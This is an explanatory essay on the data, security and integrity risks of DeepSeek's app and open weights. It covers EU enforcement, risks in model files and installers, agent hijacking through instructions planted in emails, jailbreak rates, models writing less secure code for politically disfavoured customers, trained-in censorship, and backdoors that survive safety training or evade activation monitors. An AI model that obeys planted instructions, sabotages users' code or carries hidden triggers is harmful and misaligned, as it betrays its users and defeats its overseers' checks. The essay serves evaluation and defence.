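DeepSeek stores its users' data in China, so it couldn't use TikTok's main argument, but it could argue that the GDPR's transfer rule doesn't cover its app. Guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, define a "transfer" as one organisation disclosing data to another abroad. Under these guidelines, a person who types her own details into a foreign company's website isn't making a transfer. Whether the rule applies to DeepSeek's app is therefore open to argument, but the rest of the GDPR still applies, including the duties to keep data secure and to tell users what happens to it.

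DeepSeek told Italy's regulator, the Garante, that European law didn't apply to it. On 30 January 2025 the Garante called that reply completely insufficient, ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data and opened an investigation. It acted mainly because DeepSeek had failed to explain itself and didn't need to settle the question of Chinese state access, so the order adds little to the legal analysis of Chinese surveillance. Christakis describes the order as a ban and notes that regulators in several other countries, including Lithuania, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, warned users not to enter personal or sensitive data.

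DeepSeek has since offered commitments to another Italian authority, the competition regulator, which had opened a case over whether the company warned users clearly enough that its answers could be false. The regulator then closed the case in January 2026. Offering commitments is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's earlier position that it was not active in Italy.

Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, relied on the transfer rule. In May 2025 she asked DeepSeek to meet the conditions for sending data to China, stop sending it, or withdraw its app from German stores. DeepSeek did none of these. Kamp concluded that the company had not convincingly shown that German users' data had equivalent protection in China, where she said the authorities have extensive rights to access data. Her reasoning is close to the Irish commission's, but she treated the app's direct collection of data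 as a transfer, and no court appears to have ruled on whether it is one.

She could have fined DeepSeek, but would have had trouble collecting the money from a company with no office in the EU. Instead, on 27 June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The stores must examine such a report promptly and decide for themselves whether to remove the app. Google said it was reviewing the notice, and neither company announced a removal in the following weeks. Christakis and Raj think the European cases show how little regulators can enforce beyond their own borders.

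Regulators can act much more easily against European companies that send data to DeepSeek themselves. If the firm behind the contract tool described earlier were based in Munich and used DeepSeek's API, it would be passing its customers' data to another company in China, which is clearly a transfer. A German regulator could fine the firm if it didn't assess Chinese law before sending the first contract, a requirement that TikTok failed to meet despite having far more money for lawyers.

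## What changes when the weights can be downloaded

The Munich firm could avoid sending its customers' contracts to China by downloading DeepSeek's weights and running them on its own server. DeepSeek would then have no copy for a Chinese agency to demand. This works only if none of the software installed with the weights sends the contracts out, but the firm can check its own server much more thoroughly than anyone can check DeepSeek's app.

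### Why weights cannot send anything

A file of weights contains long lists of numbers, which the serving program uses only for arithmetic. For example, if a tiny piece of a model has two weights, 0.5 and −0.2, and the program has turned the user's text into the numbers 3 and 1, the program computes 0.5 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.3 and uses the result in the next round of sums. After billions of such sums, it has a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The program picks a token with a high score, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

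To send data over a network, a program has to request a connection from the operating system. The model's arithmetic contains no such request, and changing the weights can't add one, because the computer never runs a weight as an instruction. Changing a weight from 0.5 to 0.7 only changes the numbers the model calculates. Those numbers do determine which words come out, and an agent program may act on those words, which is a separate risk.

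The Chinese military evidently expects these models to work without contact with their developers. One of its projects called for models from four Chinese companies to run on a network cut off from the internet, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

### What else is in the download

A download normally includes the weights, a configuration file that lists settings such as the number of layers, and a tokenizer that converts text into numbers and back. These are all data. The danger comes from file formats that can contain commands and from program code that some developers include.

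Many older models are stored in pickle, a format from the programming language Python, often in files ending in .bin or .pt. A pickle file can hold almost any Python object, and the computer rebuilds that object by following instructions in the file. These can include running a system command, so an attacker's code can run as soon as somebody loads the model. In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. One of them opened a connection that let a stranger control the computer.

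PyTorch, the most common software for loading such files, has refused by default to run most of these instructions since version 2.6, released in January 2025. Older versions had a similar protection that users could switch on, but PyTorch's developers disclosed a way around it a few months after 2.6 came out.

Safetensors, the format of DeepSeek's current download, avoids the problem because it has no place for instructions. The first eight bytes give the length of a header, which lists each array's name, number type, shape and position in the file. Everything after the header is numbers. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the format's software in 2023 and found no flaw that would let a file run code. A bug in any program that reads a file can still be dangerous. In 2024, researchers at Databricks found several such bugs in the software that reads GGUF, a format widely used for compressed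 models.

Some downloads also contain the developer's own Python code. Hugging Face's Transformers library can run many model designs, but a new design may need code that the library doesn't have yet, which the developer can include in the download. The library runs this code only if the user switches on an option called "trust_remote_code". DeepSeek included such code with R1, its best-known model from January 2025, and many guides told users to switch the option on. The code described how to compute the model's layers and was short enough for a programmer to read.

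Users of the current model don't need to take that risk. The loading command on DeepSeek's download page doesn't turn on the option, and vLLM has included its own code for this design since version 0.30.0.

Chat templates, the short scripts that arrange a user's messages into the form the model expects, are easier to overlook. In 2024 a researcher showed that llama-cpp-python, a popular tool for running compressed models, would run system commands hidden in a template. The tool's developers fixed the flaw. DeepSeek's current download does not include a chat template, but the compressed copies that many people use instead do.

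### Fake packages and real installers

Attackers can persuade people to install a malicious program instead of hiding code in a model. On 29 January 2025, while DeepSeek was widely in the news, somebody uploaded two packages called "deepseeek" and "deepseekai" to PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. They looked like tools for using DeepSeek's API, but nothing linked them to the company. When a programmer ran them, they collected details of the computer and stole its environment variables, which often include passwords and API keys. The Russian security company Positive Technologies found the packages, and PyPI blocked them within about an hour. By then they had been downloaded 222 times, with some of those downloads made by automated tools.

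Genuine installers also need some care. Unsloth's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017-GGUF*, a page of compressed copies of the current model, begins its instructions with a command that downloads a script from a website and immediately runs it. Nothing suggests the script is harmful, but running a script unread is a bigger risk than the one a data-only format protects against.

The serving program receives every prompt and can open network connections, so its origin matters more than that of the weights. Few companies would use DeepSeek's own serving program, DeepInfer. *DeepInfer* (2026), a post on a Korean programmers' forum, explains that the published part handles only "offline" work. Here that means processing large batches, not running without a network. The published part supports one model and two families of chips, NVIDIA's Blackwell and Huawei's Ascend 950. The post recommends the open-source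 programs vLLM or SGLang for running a service.

Employers who choose vLLM may still run some of DeepSeek's code. On some NVIDIA chips, vLLM runs the model with FlashMLA, a component for fast arithmetic that DeepSeek published in 2025. The code is public, though few employers will read it.

### Checking an installation

A technician at the Munich firm who wants to be sure that contracts stay in the building can check the installation in five steps.

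1. She computes a hash of each downloaded file and compares it with the hash on DeepSeek's download page. If they match, she has the files that DeepSeek's account published, with no damage or tampering on the way.
2. She makes sure that all the weights are in safetensors files and deletes any pickle files. Loading the weights can then no longer run hidden commands, unless the loading software has a bug.
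3. She gets vLLM from its official source and leaves the option for bundled code off. If the model loads, it is running on vLLM's code and not on code from the download.
4. She disconnects the server from the network and asks the model a question. vLLM's guide suggests 17 × 19. If the answer is 323, the server can produce answers without outside help, so it isn't simply passing prompts to DeepSeek.
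5. She reconnects the server behind outbound filtering, which lets it answer employees' computers but blocks and logs every attempt to contact an outside address. After a few weeks of normal use, she reads the log to see what would have left the building.

The first step depends on the hash being right. An attacker who took over DeepSeek's Hugging Face account could replace both the file and its hash. DeepSeek also publishes the weights on ModelScope, a site run by Alibaba, so the technician can compare the two copies. A matching hash shows who published the file, but not what they put in it. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can verify a model's files but still have to trust the developer about how it was made. They would have to do so even if DeepSeek published its training data, because repeating the training doesn't produce exactly the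 same weights.

The fourth step has a limit too, because a program could detect that it had no connection, save the prompts and send them later. The filter therefore has to stay in place after the test.

The log will probably contain some entries even if nothing is wrong. By default, vLLM sends its developers usage statistics, such as the processor type and the model's design, and Hugging Face's software checks for newer files. The technician can switch both off. If an unfamiliar address remains, she can look for the program that tried to reach it, but this isn't urgent because the filter has already blocked the data.

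To work, the filter should run on a separate device, such as the office firewall, because a malicious program with enough control over the server could change filtering rules stored on it. The filter should also block lookups of outside server names, because a program can hide data in the name it looks up. For example, a lookup of "contract-text-here.example.com" will reach whoever runs example.com even if the filter blocks every other connection.

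This is a much stronger check than the traffic tests of DeepSeek's app, which only sample the app's behaviour and can miss leaks that are rare or depend on conditions that didn't arise during testing. A filter blocks the first attempt to send data, whenever it happens and whatever triggers it. The technician still has to watch the list of exceptions, such as a search engine that she lets the model use.

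Her results also remain valid as long as the files and programs stay the same. Users of a hosted service have no such assurance. DeepSeek (2026) announced that from 14 September it would send all API requests for its larger V4-Pro model to V4.1-Flash. In early November a developer found that "V4 Pro" now passed 32 of his 50 test tasks, up from 24 for the August version. *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site Kuai Keji, concluded that DeepSeek was quietly testing an unreleased V4.1 Pro. The switch that DeepSeek had already announced might also explain the improvement, and the developer could not tell from outside what had changed.

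A developer or government also cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China write that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Such a rule could stop the technician from getting the next version, but she could still use the one she has.

### How much hardware it takes

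A server runs a large model quickly only if all or nearly all of the weights fit in its processors' memory. R1 has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 GB at one byte each. An eight-processor server with 141 GB per processor has 8 × 141 = 1,128 GB, which leaves 457 GB for the text being processed and other working data. An older eight-processor server with 80 GB per processor has only 640 GB, so R1's weights don't all fit.

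The download size of V4.1-Flash-1017 is harder to calculate. DeepSeek's figure of 552 billion weights leaves out another 197 billion in two large tables, which the model uses to look up short sequences of tokens. At one byte per weight, the total would be about 749 GB. According to vLLM, the download is only about 511 GB, because most of the weights take up half a byte.

| Part of the download | Numbers stored (billions) | Space for each | Total space |
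|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, the specialised parts of the model | 557 | 4 bits | 279 GB |
| Lookup tables | 197 | 8 bits | 197 GB |
| Other layers | 7 | 8 bits | 7 GB |
| Vocabulary | 2 | Mostly 16 bits | 4 GB |
| Scaling factors for the compressed numbers | 24 | 8 bits | 24 GB |
| Whole download | | | 511 GB |

The experts come to slightly more than 552 billion because they include a small component that predicts several tokens ahead. For each token, the model uses only six of the 384 experts in a layer, plus one that it always uses. The next token may need a different six, so the server has to keep all the experts ready.

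vLLM recommends adding about a fifth for working space, which brings the requirement to 614 GB. The eight-processor server therefore has more room to spare with this model than with R1. Long documents add little, since even a prompt of a million tokens takes up less than 1 GB of the main working memory. Four of the same processors are enough if the lookup tables stay in the server's ordinary memory.

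For a small firm, such a server is expensive compared with paying for each request. Suppose renting one costs $25 an hour, or $600 a day. DeepSeek charges 60 cents per million output tokens at off-peak times and twice that at peak times, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* (Franzen, 2026). At the off-peak price, $600 would buy a billion output tokens. If the firm's employees generate ten million a day, the API would charge $6 for the output, plus something for the input. By renting the server instead, the firm would be paying most of the other $594 for privacy and control.

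### The smaller versions people run at home

Hardly anyone has an eight-processor server at home, so many people who say they run DeepSeek on a laptop are using one of six smaller models that the company published alongside R1. DeepSeek made them by training existing Qwen models and Meta's Llama models further on R1's answers. They have 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights. At half a byte per weight, one with 8 billion takes up about 4 GB and fits on an ordinary laptop. Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, offers them under the name "deepseek-r1" and downloads one of the small ones unless the user asks for another size.

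Prompts stay on the user's own machine, whether it's a laptop or a large server, as long as the program running the model sends nothing out. But the laptop user isn't running R1, so R1's test results, good or bad, are weak evidence about the model on the laptop.

Others run a compressed version of the full model, in which each weight is rounded to one of a few allowed values so that it takes up fewer bits. Unsloth used two sets of texts to measure how often its compressed copies of V4.1-Flash-1017 choose the same next token as the original.

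| Download size | Memory for the weights, with the lookup tables on disk | Same next token as the original |
|---|---|---|
| 233 GB | 122 GB | 82.8% and 85.1% |
| 335 GB | 200 GB | 91.5% and 93.3% |
| 424 GB | 262 GB | 96.0% and 96.8% |
| 501 GB | 298 GB | 98.2% and 98.5% |
| 508 GB | 306 GB | 98.5% and 98.7% |

The smallest copy runs on a computer with 128 GB of memory, which some high-end laptops have. It stores most weights in fewer than two bits each on average, and it picks a different token than the original model does roughly one time in six. Many of those differences are harmless, such as "big" in place of "large", but they can add up in a long answer or in code. Even the largest copy, which Unsloth calls lossless, doesn't match the original every time, probably because different programs round their sums slightly differently.

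Unsloth's compressed copies can't be checked against DeepSeek's hashes, because compression changes the files. A user can confirm that a copy comes from Unsloth, but then has to trust that Unsloth changed only the precision. Copies from unknown accounts deserve more suspicion. Zingg and colleagues list people who redistribute a malicious version of a model among the attackers users should consider.

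### Running the model on someone else's servers

Most companies that want DeepSeek's model but not DeepSeek's servers will pay a third-party host, which then receives their prompts instead of DeepSeek.

Of the three largest American cloud companies, Microsoft and Amazon added R1 to their catalogues within about ten days of its release, and Google followed later in 2025. By early 2026 all three also sold access to newer DeepSeek models. The catalogues change every few months, so a buyer has to check which versions are available and in which countries they run. If a model isn't listed, a customer can still rent a server of the size described above from any of the three, install the weights, and carry out most of the technician's checks.

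Microsoft has treated DeepSeek's app and its weights differently. In May 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that employees weren't allowed to use the app because of the risk that data would end up in China and that propaganda would influence the answers. Microsoft was selling access to R1 at the time. Smith said the company had been able to examine and modify the model, which it couldn't have done with the app.

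Running Chinese models in the US substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China, according to IANS's summary of the House committees' report. Airbnb runs Qwen models this way. The finding is more convincing because it weakens the committees' own case for using Chinese models less, and it makes sense because the prompts go to servers in the US. But it covers only direct transfer. A host could still pass prompts on, lose them to hackers or hand them to its own government.

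A customer therefore has to ask the host roughly what they would have asked DeepSeek. They need to know:

- in which country the servers are, and who owns the host
- how long it keeps prompts, and whether it trains on them
- which employees and subcontractors can read its logs.

Amazon, for example, says that it doesn't use prompts for training or share them with the developers of the models it hosts, and that those developers can't access the systems that run their models. Customers can't verify this, but they have a contract they can enforce in a court they know, and Amazon would lose far more than one customer if it were caught lying. A little-known host with very low prices has less to lose. Using a host in Frankfurt with a Chinese parent company brings back much of the legal problem the customer wanted to avoid.

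Some services pass each request to one of several outside hosts, depending on price and availability, instead of running models themselves. DeepSeek can be one of those hosts, so a customer who picks a DeepSeek model on such a service may be sending prompts to China unless they restrict the choice of host in the settings.

With open weights, customers can check a host by running the same weights elsewhere and comparing the answers, which is impossible with a closed model such as Claude. In 2025 Moonshot published a test of this kind for Kimi and found that some hosts' versions made many more errors than its own when using tools. A host may have compressed the weights or chosen other settings, so such differences don't prove that it swapped the model. Even a setting with the same name can differ. According to vLLM, "high" reasoning effort means 75 out of 100 on DeepSeek's API but 50 in vLLM,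 so the same weights can give a shorter and worse answer on another company's server. Comparing answers also doesn't show whether the host kept a copy of the prompt.

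## What running the model yourself does not rule out

The technician in Munich can be fairly sure that neither the weights nor the serving program sends contracts out on its own, but she hasn't checked what the model writes. A bad answer can mislead an employee who reads it, or cause a program that acts on it to email a contract to a stranger.

### From answers to actions

A model produces only text, even when it works as an agent. Suppose an employee asks the firm's agent to summarise the day's emails about a contract.

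1. The agent program gives the model her request and a list of tools, such as "read email" and "send email".
2. The model writes a short, structured request to read the emails.
3. The agent program recognises the request, fetches the emails and adds them to the prompt.
4. The model writes either the summary or another tool request.
5. If it writes a request to send an email, with an address and an attachment, the program sends it.

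The weights are still only used for arithmetic. The agent program opens the connection, with the firm's permission. Outbound filtering may not help, because a firm that lets its agent send email has to let it reach the mail server.

A self-hosted model can do harm for three reasons. Outsiders may exploit a weakness in it by planting instructions in something it reads. Its training may have skewed its behaviour on certain subjects, perhaps unintentionally. Or somebody may have deliberately given it a backdoor. Investigators have measured many models' weakness to planted instructions and found some evidence of skew, but they have much less evidence about backdoors.

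### Hijacked agents

One of the emails in the example might contain an instruction for the agent to forward the whole contract folder to an outside address. The model receives the employee's request and the stranger's email as one text, and it can't reliably distinguish which instructions to follow. If it follows the stranger's instruction, the stranger has hijacked the agent.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, explains how to test for this in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025). Its testers used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces from the Swiss university ETH Zurich. Each test pairs an ordinary task with a malicious one hidden in the data, and an agent fails if it completes the malicious task.

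The result depends heavily on how hard the testers try. The strongest existing attack hijacked an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11% of tests, but new attacks designed for that model raised the rate to 81%. CAISI also tried five malicious tasks 25 times each, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have worked, so the agent must have resisted some of the tasks nearly every time.

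On 30 September 2025, CAISI published the evaluation that Christakis cites. It compared three locally run DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model in the evaluation, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents based on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. The ratio doesn't show how often agents were hijacked, since rates of 12% and 1% would produce the same ratio as 60% and 5%.

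CAISI also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts that a user writes to make a model ignore its rules. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Because the attacker in a jailbreak is the user, this matters less to the Munich firm unless it lets strangers use the model.

CAISI's announcement quoted the US commerce secretary saying "American AI dominates", and the agency has a presidential mandate to evaluate Chinese models. Both are reasons to look for independent confirmation of its findings, but the gaps it reported are large, and it has since reported a good result for a Chinese model.

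### Newer hijacking tests

Most of CAISI's later work on DeepSeek and Kimi doesn't measure hijacking, or how easily others could turn a model against its user. Its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only capability and cost, and put the model about eight months behind the leading American ones. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025 for capability and censorship. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined how well Kimi K3 could attack other systems.

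The newest hijacking results are in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), which compares Zhipu's GLM-5.2 with other models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. The testers downloaded the Chinese models' weights and ran them on their own servers. They hid attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents, and for each model chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks.

None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. When an automated system designed new attacks against each model, GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. CAISI charted the rates but did not list the figures for DeepSeek V4 or Kimi K2.6. It used a different test from AgentDojo, so its results don't show whether DeepSeek has narrowed the twelvefold gap. CAISI does not appear to have published a hijacking result for V4.1-Flash, the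 model the technician would install.

Part of the remaining gap may come from software around the models. CAISI tested the American models with their makers' additional safeguards on. It tested the Chinese models without additional safeguards, which is how a self-hosting firm would normally run them, though the firm could add its own.

American models are vulnerable too. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, though far more often against some than others. Attacks that worked on the more secure models often worked on the less secure ones.

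Open weights also help attackers, who can practise on their own copy for as long as they like without anyone noticing. The firm should therefore assume that a determined attacker can hijack its agent, whichever model it uses.

The programmer Simon Willison argues that an agent is most dangerous when it can see private data, read text from strangers and send data out. Removing any one of these abilities makes theft much harder. The Munich agent, for example, could be allowed to read contracts and incoming email but only draft replies, which an employee would check and send.

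### Insecure code for some customers

A model can also write insecure code without anyone attacking it. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, reports that R1 wrote insecure code more often when the prompt mentioned subjects that are sensitive in China. CrowdStrike tested the full model directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app or API could not have affected the results.

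The researchers gave 50 programming tasks to R1, changing only a phrase that said who the code was for, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They used 121 versions of each task, including one that named no customer, and ran each version five times, for a total of 30,250 answers. Another language model then rated how secure the code was. On a sample of 85 answers that a person had also rated, the rating model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

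R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when no customer was named, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or about eight percentage points. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

In a follow-up test, the researchers asked R1 for a website for Uyghurs. R1 built one with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but the site didn't check whether visitors had logged in, so anyone could open all of it. When the researchers asked for a football fan club's website instead, the flaws were much less serious.

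The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If each rate is based on 250 answers (50 tasks, five times each), chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time. With 120 phrases, that would mean three or four such differences even if the phrases had no effect. Chance is less likely to explain a pattern of increases involving Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong. But CrowdStrike did not publish the rates for all its phrases, so outsiders can't check how consistent the pattern is.

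### Why the code might get worse

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to follow "core socialist values", so DeepSeek probably trained the model to give politically acceptable answers. CrowdStrike suggests that this training may have taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that the association affected its code.

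Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow task makes a model behave badly on others. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) demonstrates a related effect in DeepSeek-V3.1. After training that included insecure code, the model still behaved well in ordinary tests, but it gave harmful answers when a system prompt (hidden instructions from the product's maker) put it in a coding context. It did so more often when the training included more insecure code. CrowdStrike's explanation is that political training led to insecure code. The experiment makes this more plausible but doesn't confirm it, because the researchers trained the model on insecure code and looked for harmful answers.

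A simpler possibility is that any emotionally or politically charged subject makes the model's code worse. One of CrowdStrike's phrases referred to the Islamic State, and the rate for that phrase would help test this, but CrowdStrike did not publish it.

### Later tests of Chinese coding models

The consulting firm Booz Allen (2026) ran a similar test on four newer Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6. Its technical appendix, *What's in America's Code?*, reports that three of the four Chinese models wrote code with higher vulnerability scores when the customer was a US federal agency than when no customer was named. The score rose by 130% for Qwen3-Coder and by 20% or less for DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5. It did not change for Kimi K2.5.

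These figures are based on rather little data. Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs, largely because the models often refused. That averages about eight scored answers for each combination of the five models and 27 phrases. Booz Allen also writes in the appendix that the Chinese models refused every task directed against China, but the chart there shows no refusal rate above 80%.

Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, describes a more direct test by Hirundo, a company that sells modified models. Its researchers repeatedly asked a small version of Qwen3-Coder to build the same web service, changing only the customer, and then attacked the resulting apps. The apps for a US defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than those for a Chinese one. The rates were 70% and 59%, according to 三村 (2026), in *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立*.

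| Study | Model | Customers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | R1 | None named; an industrial control system in Tibet | Vulnerable code in 19% and 27.2% of answers |
| Booz Allen | Qwen3-Coder | None named; a US federal agency | Vulnerability score 130% higher for the agency |
| Hirundo | Qwen3-Coder, small version | Chinese and US defence contractors | 59% and 70% of apps hackable |

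Hirundo's result is easier to trust than a score assigned by another language model, because an attack on a running app either works or doesn't. With 190 apps per customer, chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% or 3% of the time. Hirundo also found no such gap in its modified version of the model, which had the political training removed. That supports CrowdStrike's explanation, but Hirundo sells the modification, so someone else should repeat the test.

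The 59% may be the most important number for a buyer. Most of the apps were hackable even for the favoured customer, so the firm would need to test this model's code carefully whoever it was for. Asking for secure code in the prompt did not close the gap. Booz Allen found that standard security scanners missed many flaws that appeared only when testers attacked the software. The House Homeland Security Committee also warned in November that ordinary evaluations may miss such differences.

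### Censorship in the weights

Running a model on your own server removes any filter DeepSeek applies in its app, but not censorship trained into the model. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of CrowdStrike's tests, while Western models almost always wrote it. In some of these cases, the reasoning R1 writes before answering included a detailed plan for the program, but the answer was only a refusal. CrowdStrike ran the model without any outside filter, so the refusals must have come from the weights.

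Censorship also affects factual answers. In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. The language of the prompt can make a large difference. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers matched about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, so a firm that tests a model only in English may miss a problem that affects its Chinese-speaking customers.

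*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), however, found a difference between two copies of R1. On 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China, one copy's answers differed markedly from those of a group of mostly Western models, but the answers from a copy hosted by Amazon did not. Amazon's service may have added its own instructions or used different settings, or the other copy may have had an additional filter. CrowdStrike tested the raw weights, so its results are better evidence about the model itself.

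Users who have a copy of the weights can retrain a model to remove much of the censorship. Luria reports that Hirundo reduced the share of censored or party-aligned answers from one Qwen model from 89.8% to 2.8%, on the company's own test. A firm that only summarises contracts may never notice the censorship, but a newspaper or a school probably would.

### Deliberate backdoors

A backdoor is harder to find than the flaws above because whoever planted it wants the model to pass its tests. Researchers have trained models to leak data through their tools when a chosen condition is met, so a backdoor in an agent is a real threat.

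Nobody appears to have publicly shown a deliberate backdoor in any official release from a Chinese developer. Luria calls the findings of CrowdStrike and Booz Allen "early evidence of backdoors", but neither study shows that anyone intended the effect. A saboteur would usually want something more reliable than a rise from 19% to 27%, though a subtle one might prefer a small effect that looks like an accident, and the tests can't exclude that. Booz Allen's statement that the models "did not generate backdoors" refers to the code they wrote, not to their weights.

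The lack of a confirmed case is reassuring only if investigators would probably have found one. Trying many prompts is unlikely to uncover a secret phrase. R1 has a vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens, so a five-token phrase could be any of about 3.6 × 10²⁵ combinations. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take more than a billion years. A broad condition, such as any mention of Tibet, is much easier to find if somebody thinks to test it.

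Ordinary safety training may not remove a backdoor either. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived later safety training. When the researchers provoked bad behaviour and trained against it, some models became better at recognising the real trigger, so the backdoor remained but was hidden.

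### Scanning for hidden triggers

Investigators don't have to guess a backdoor's trigger at random, because a model often memorises some of the examples used to plant the backdoor. The scanner Microsoft researchers describe in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) prompts a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then checks which fragments cause unusual patterns in its output and internal activity. Investigators can use it without knowing the trigger or the harmful behaviour in advance.

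The scanner found 36 of the 41 models (88%) that the researchers had trained to give a fixed response to a trigger, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The largest of these models had 14 billion weights, while R1 has 671 billion. The method works best when the backdoor always produces much the same output. A backdoor that writes slightly different insecure code each time is harder to catch, though the scanner found working triggers for most of a smaller group of such models.

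Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. The result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 21%, by the formula used earlier for clean app sessions. If that were the true rate and one model in a hundred had a backdoor, about 96 of every 100 alarms would be false. An alarm should therefore prompt a closer examination before anyone makes an accusation.

Closer examination can be difficult too. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, the organisers told contestants which harmful outputs they had planted in a language model and asked for the triggers. Maloyan and colleagues (2024) report that even the best entries recovered only about 16% of the planted triggers, roughly as many as a simple method of guessing. Contestants found other text that produced the same outputs much more easily. So an investigator who finds a phrase that makes a DeepSeek model misbehave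 may have found a weakness that nobody planted.

### Reading a model's internal activity

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A probe is a small program trained to recognise a pattern in them. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers built probes that detected when models like those in the year experiment were about to misbehave. More than 99% of the time, the probe gave a higher warning score to a case in which the model would misbehave than to one in which it wouldn't.

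A probe might raise a warning when an unknown trigger arrives, before the agent acts, but it can't find the trigger in advance. The technician could install one because having the weights gives her access to the model's activations, which a customer of DeepSeek's API doesn't see.

The Anthropic researchers had planted these backdoors themselves and warned that probes might do worse on models that became deceptive in another way. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey et al., 2024) trained models with backdoors to avoid this kind of detection, and several detectors missed them. A developer planning a backdoor could train a model the same way against any detector already public.

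### Comparing two sets of weights

If investigators have an earlier, clean version of a model, they can subtract its weights from those of the later version and study what changed. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) looked for the main directions in which training had moved the weights, then monitored the model for activity along them. The method stopped up to 100% of attempts to use backdoors that switched off a model's safety rules, with false alarms on fewer than 1.2% of ordinary prompts.

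Comparing a model with the one it was made from is most useful for checking copies that other people have altered. If a stranger offers a version of DeepSeek's model trained for legal work, a technician can compare it with DeepSeek's own release. The comparison is much less useful for checking the official release. DeepSeek published the base model it made R1 from, but it trained both, so a backdoor could be in both and would not show up as a difference.

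### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The measured success rates are weak evidence of how well these methods would work against the best possible backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient test.

They imagined an examiner, A, who receives either a clean model, *f*, or a version with a backdoor, *g*, and answers 1 if she thinks it has one. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every examiner with realistic computing power,

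|Pr[A(*f*) = 1] − Pr[A(*g*) = 1]| is negligible.

She is almost equally likely to raise the alarm for the clean model and the other one, so she learns very little from her test.

The paper's two main results differ in what the examiner can see. If she can only send inputs and read the outputs, someone can add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The backdoor uses digital signatures, which are easy to check but practically impossible to forge without a secret key. It activates only when an input contains a valid hidden signature, so finding such an input by testing would mean forging a signature.

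The other result is more worrying for open weights, because it lets the examiner read all the weights and the training data. It shows that undetectable backdoors are still possible, but only for certain simple kinds of model, and only if a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe to be hard really is hard. The proof does not cover large language models. Draguns and colleagues (2024) later built backdoors for the type of network that language models use. Examiners who have the weights still can't activate these backdoors without the key, but this is a weaker property than being undetectable.

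These proofs rule out a scanner that catches every backdoor. They don't show that anyone has planted such a backdoor in a useful model, or that scanners can't catch cruder ones. It may also be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and other colleagues showed in 2024 that this works for some simple mathematical tasks.

### What openness gives examiners

Anyone who has the weights can use all the methods above, while a customer of a closed model can only send prompts and compare the answers. This includes companies that use American models such as Claude or GPT through an API. They can't scan the weights for a backdoor, so they have to trust the developer and whoever the developer lets inspect them.

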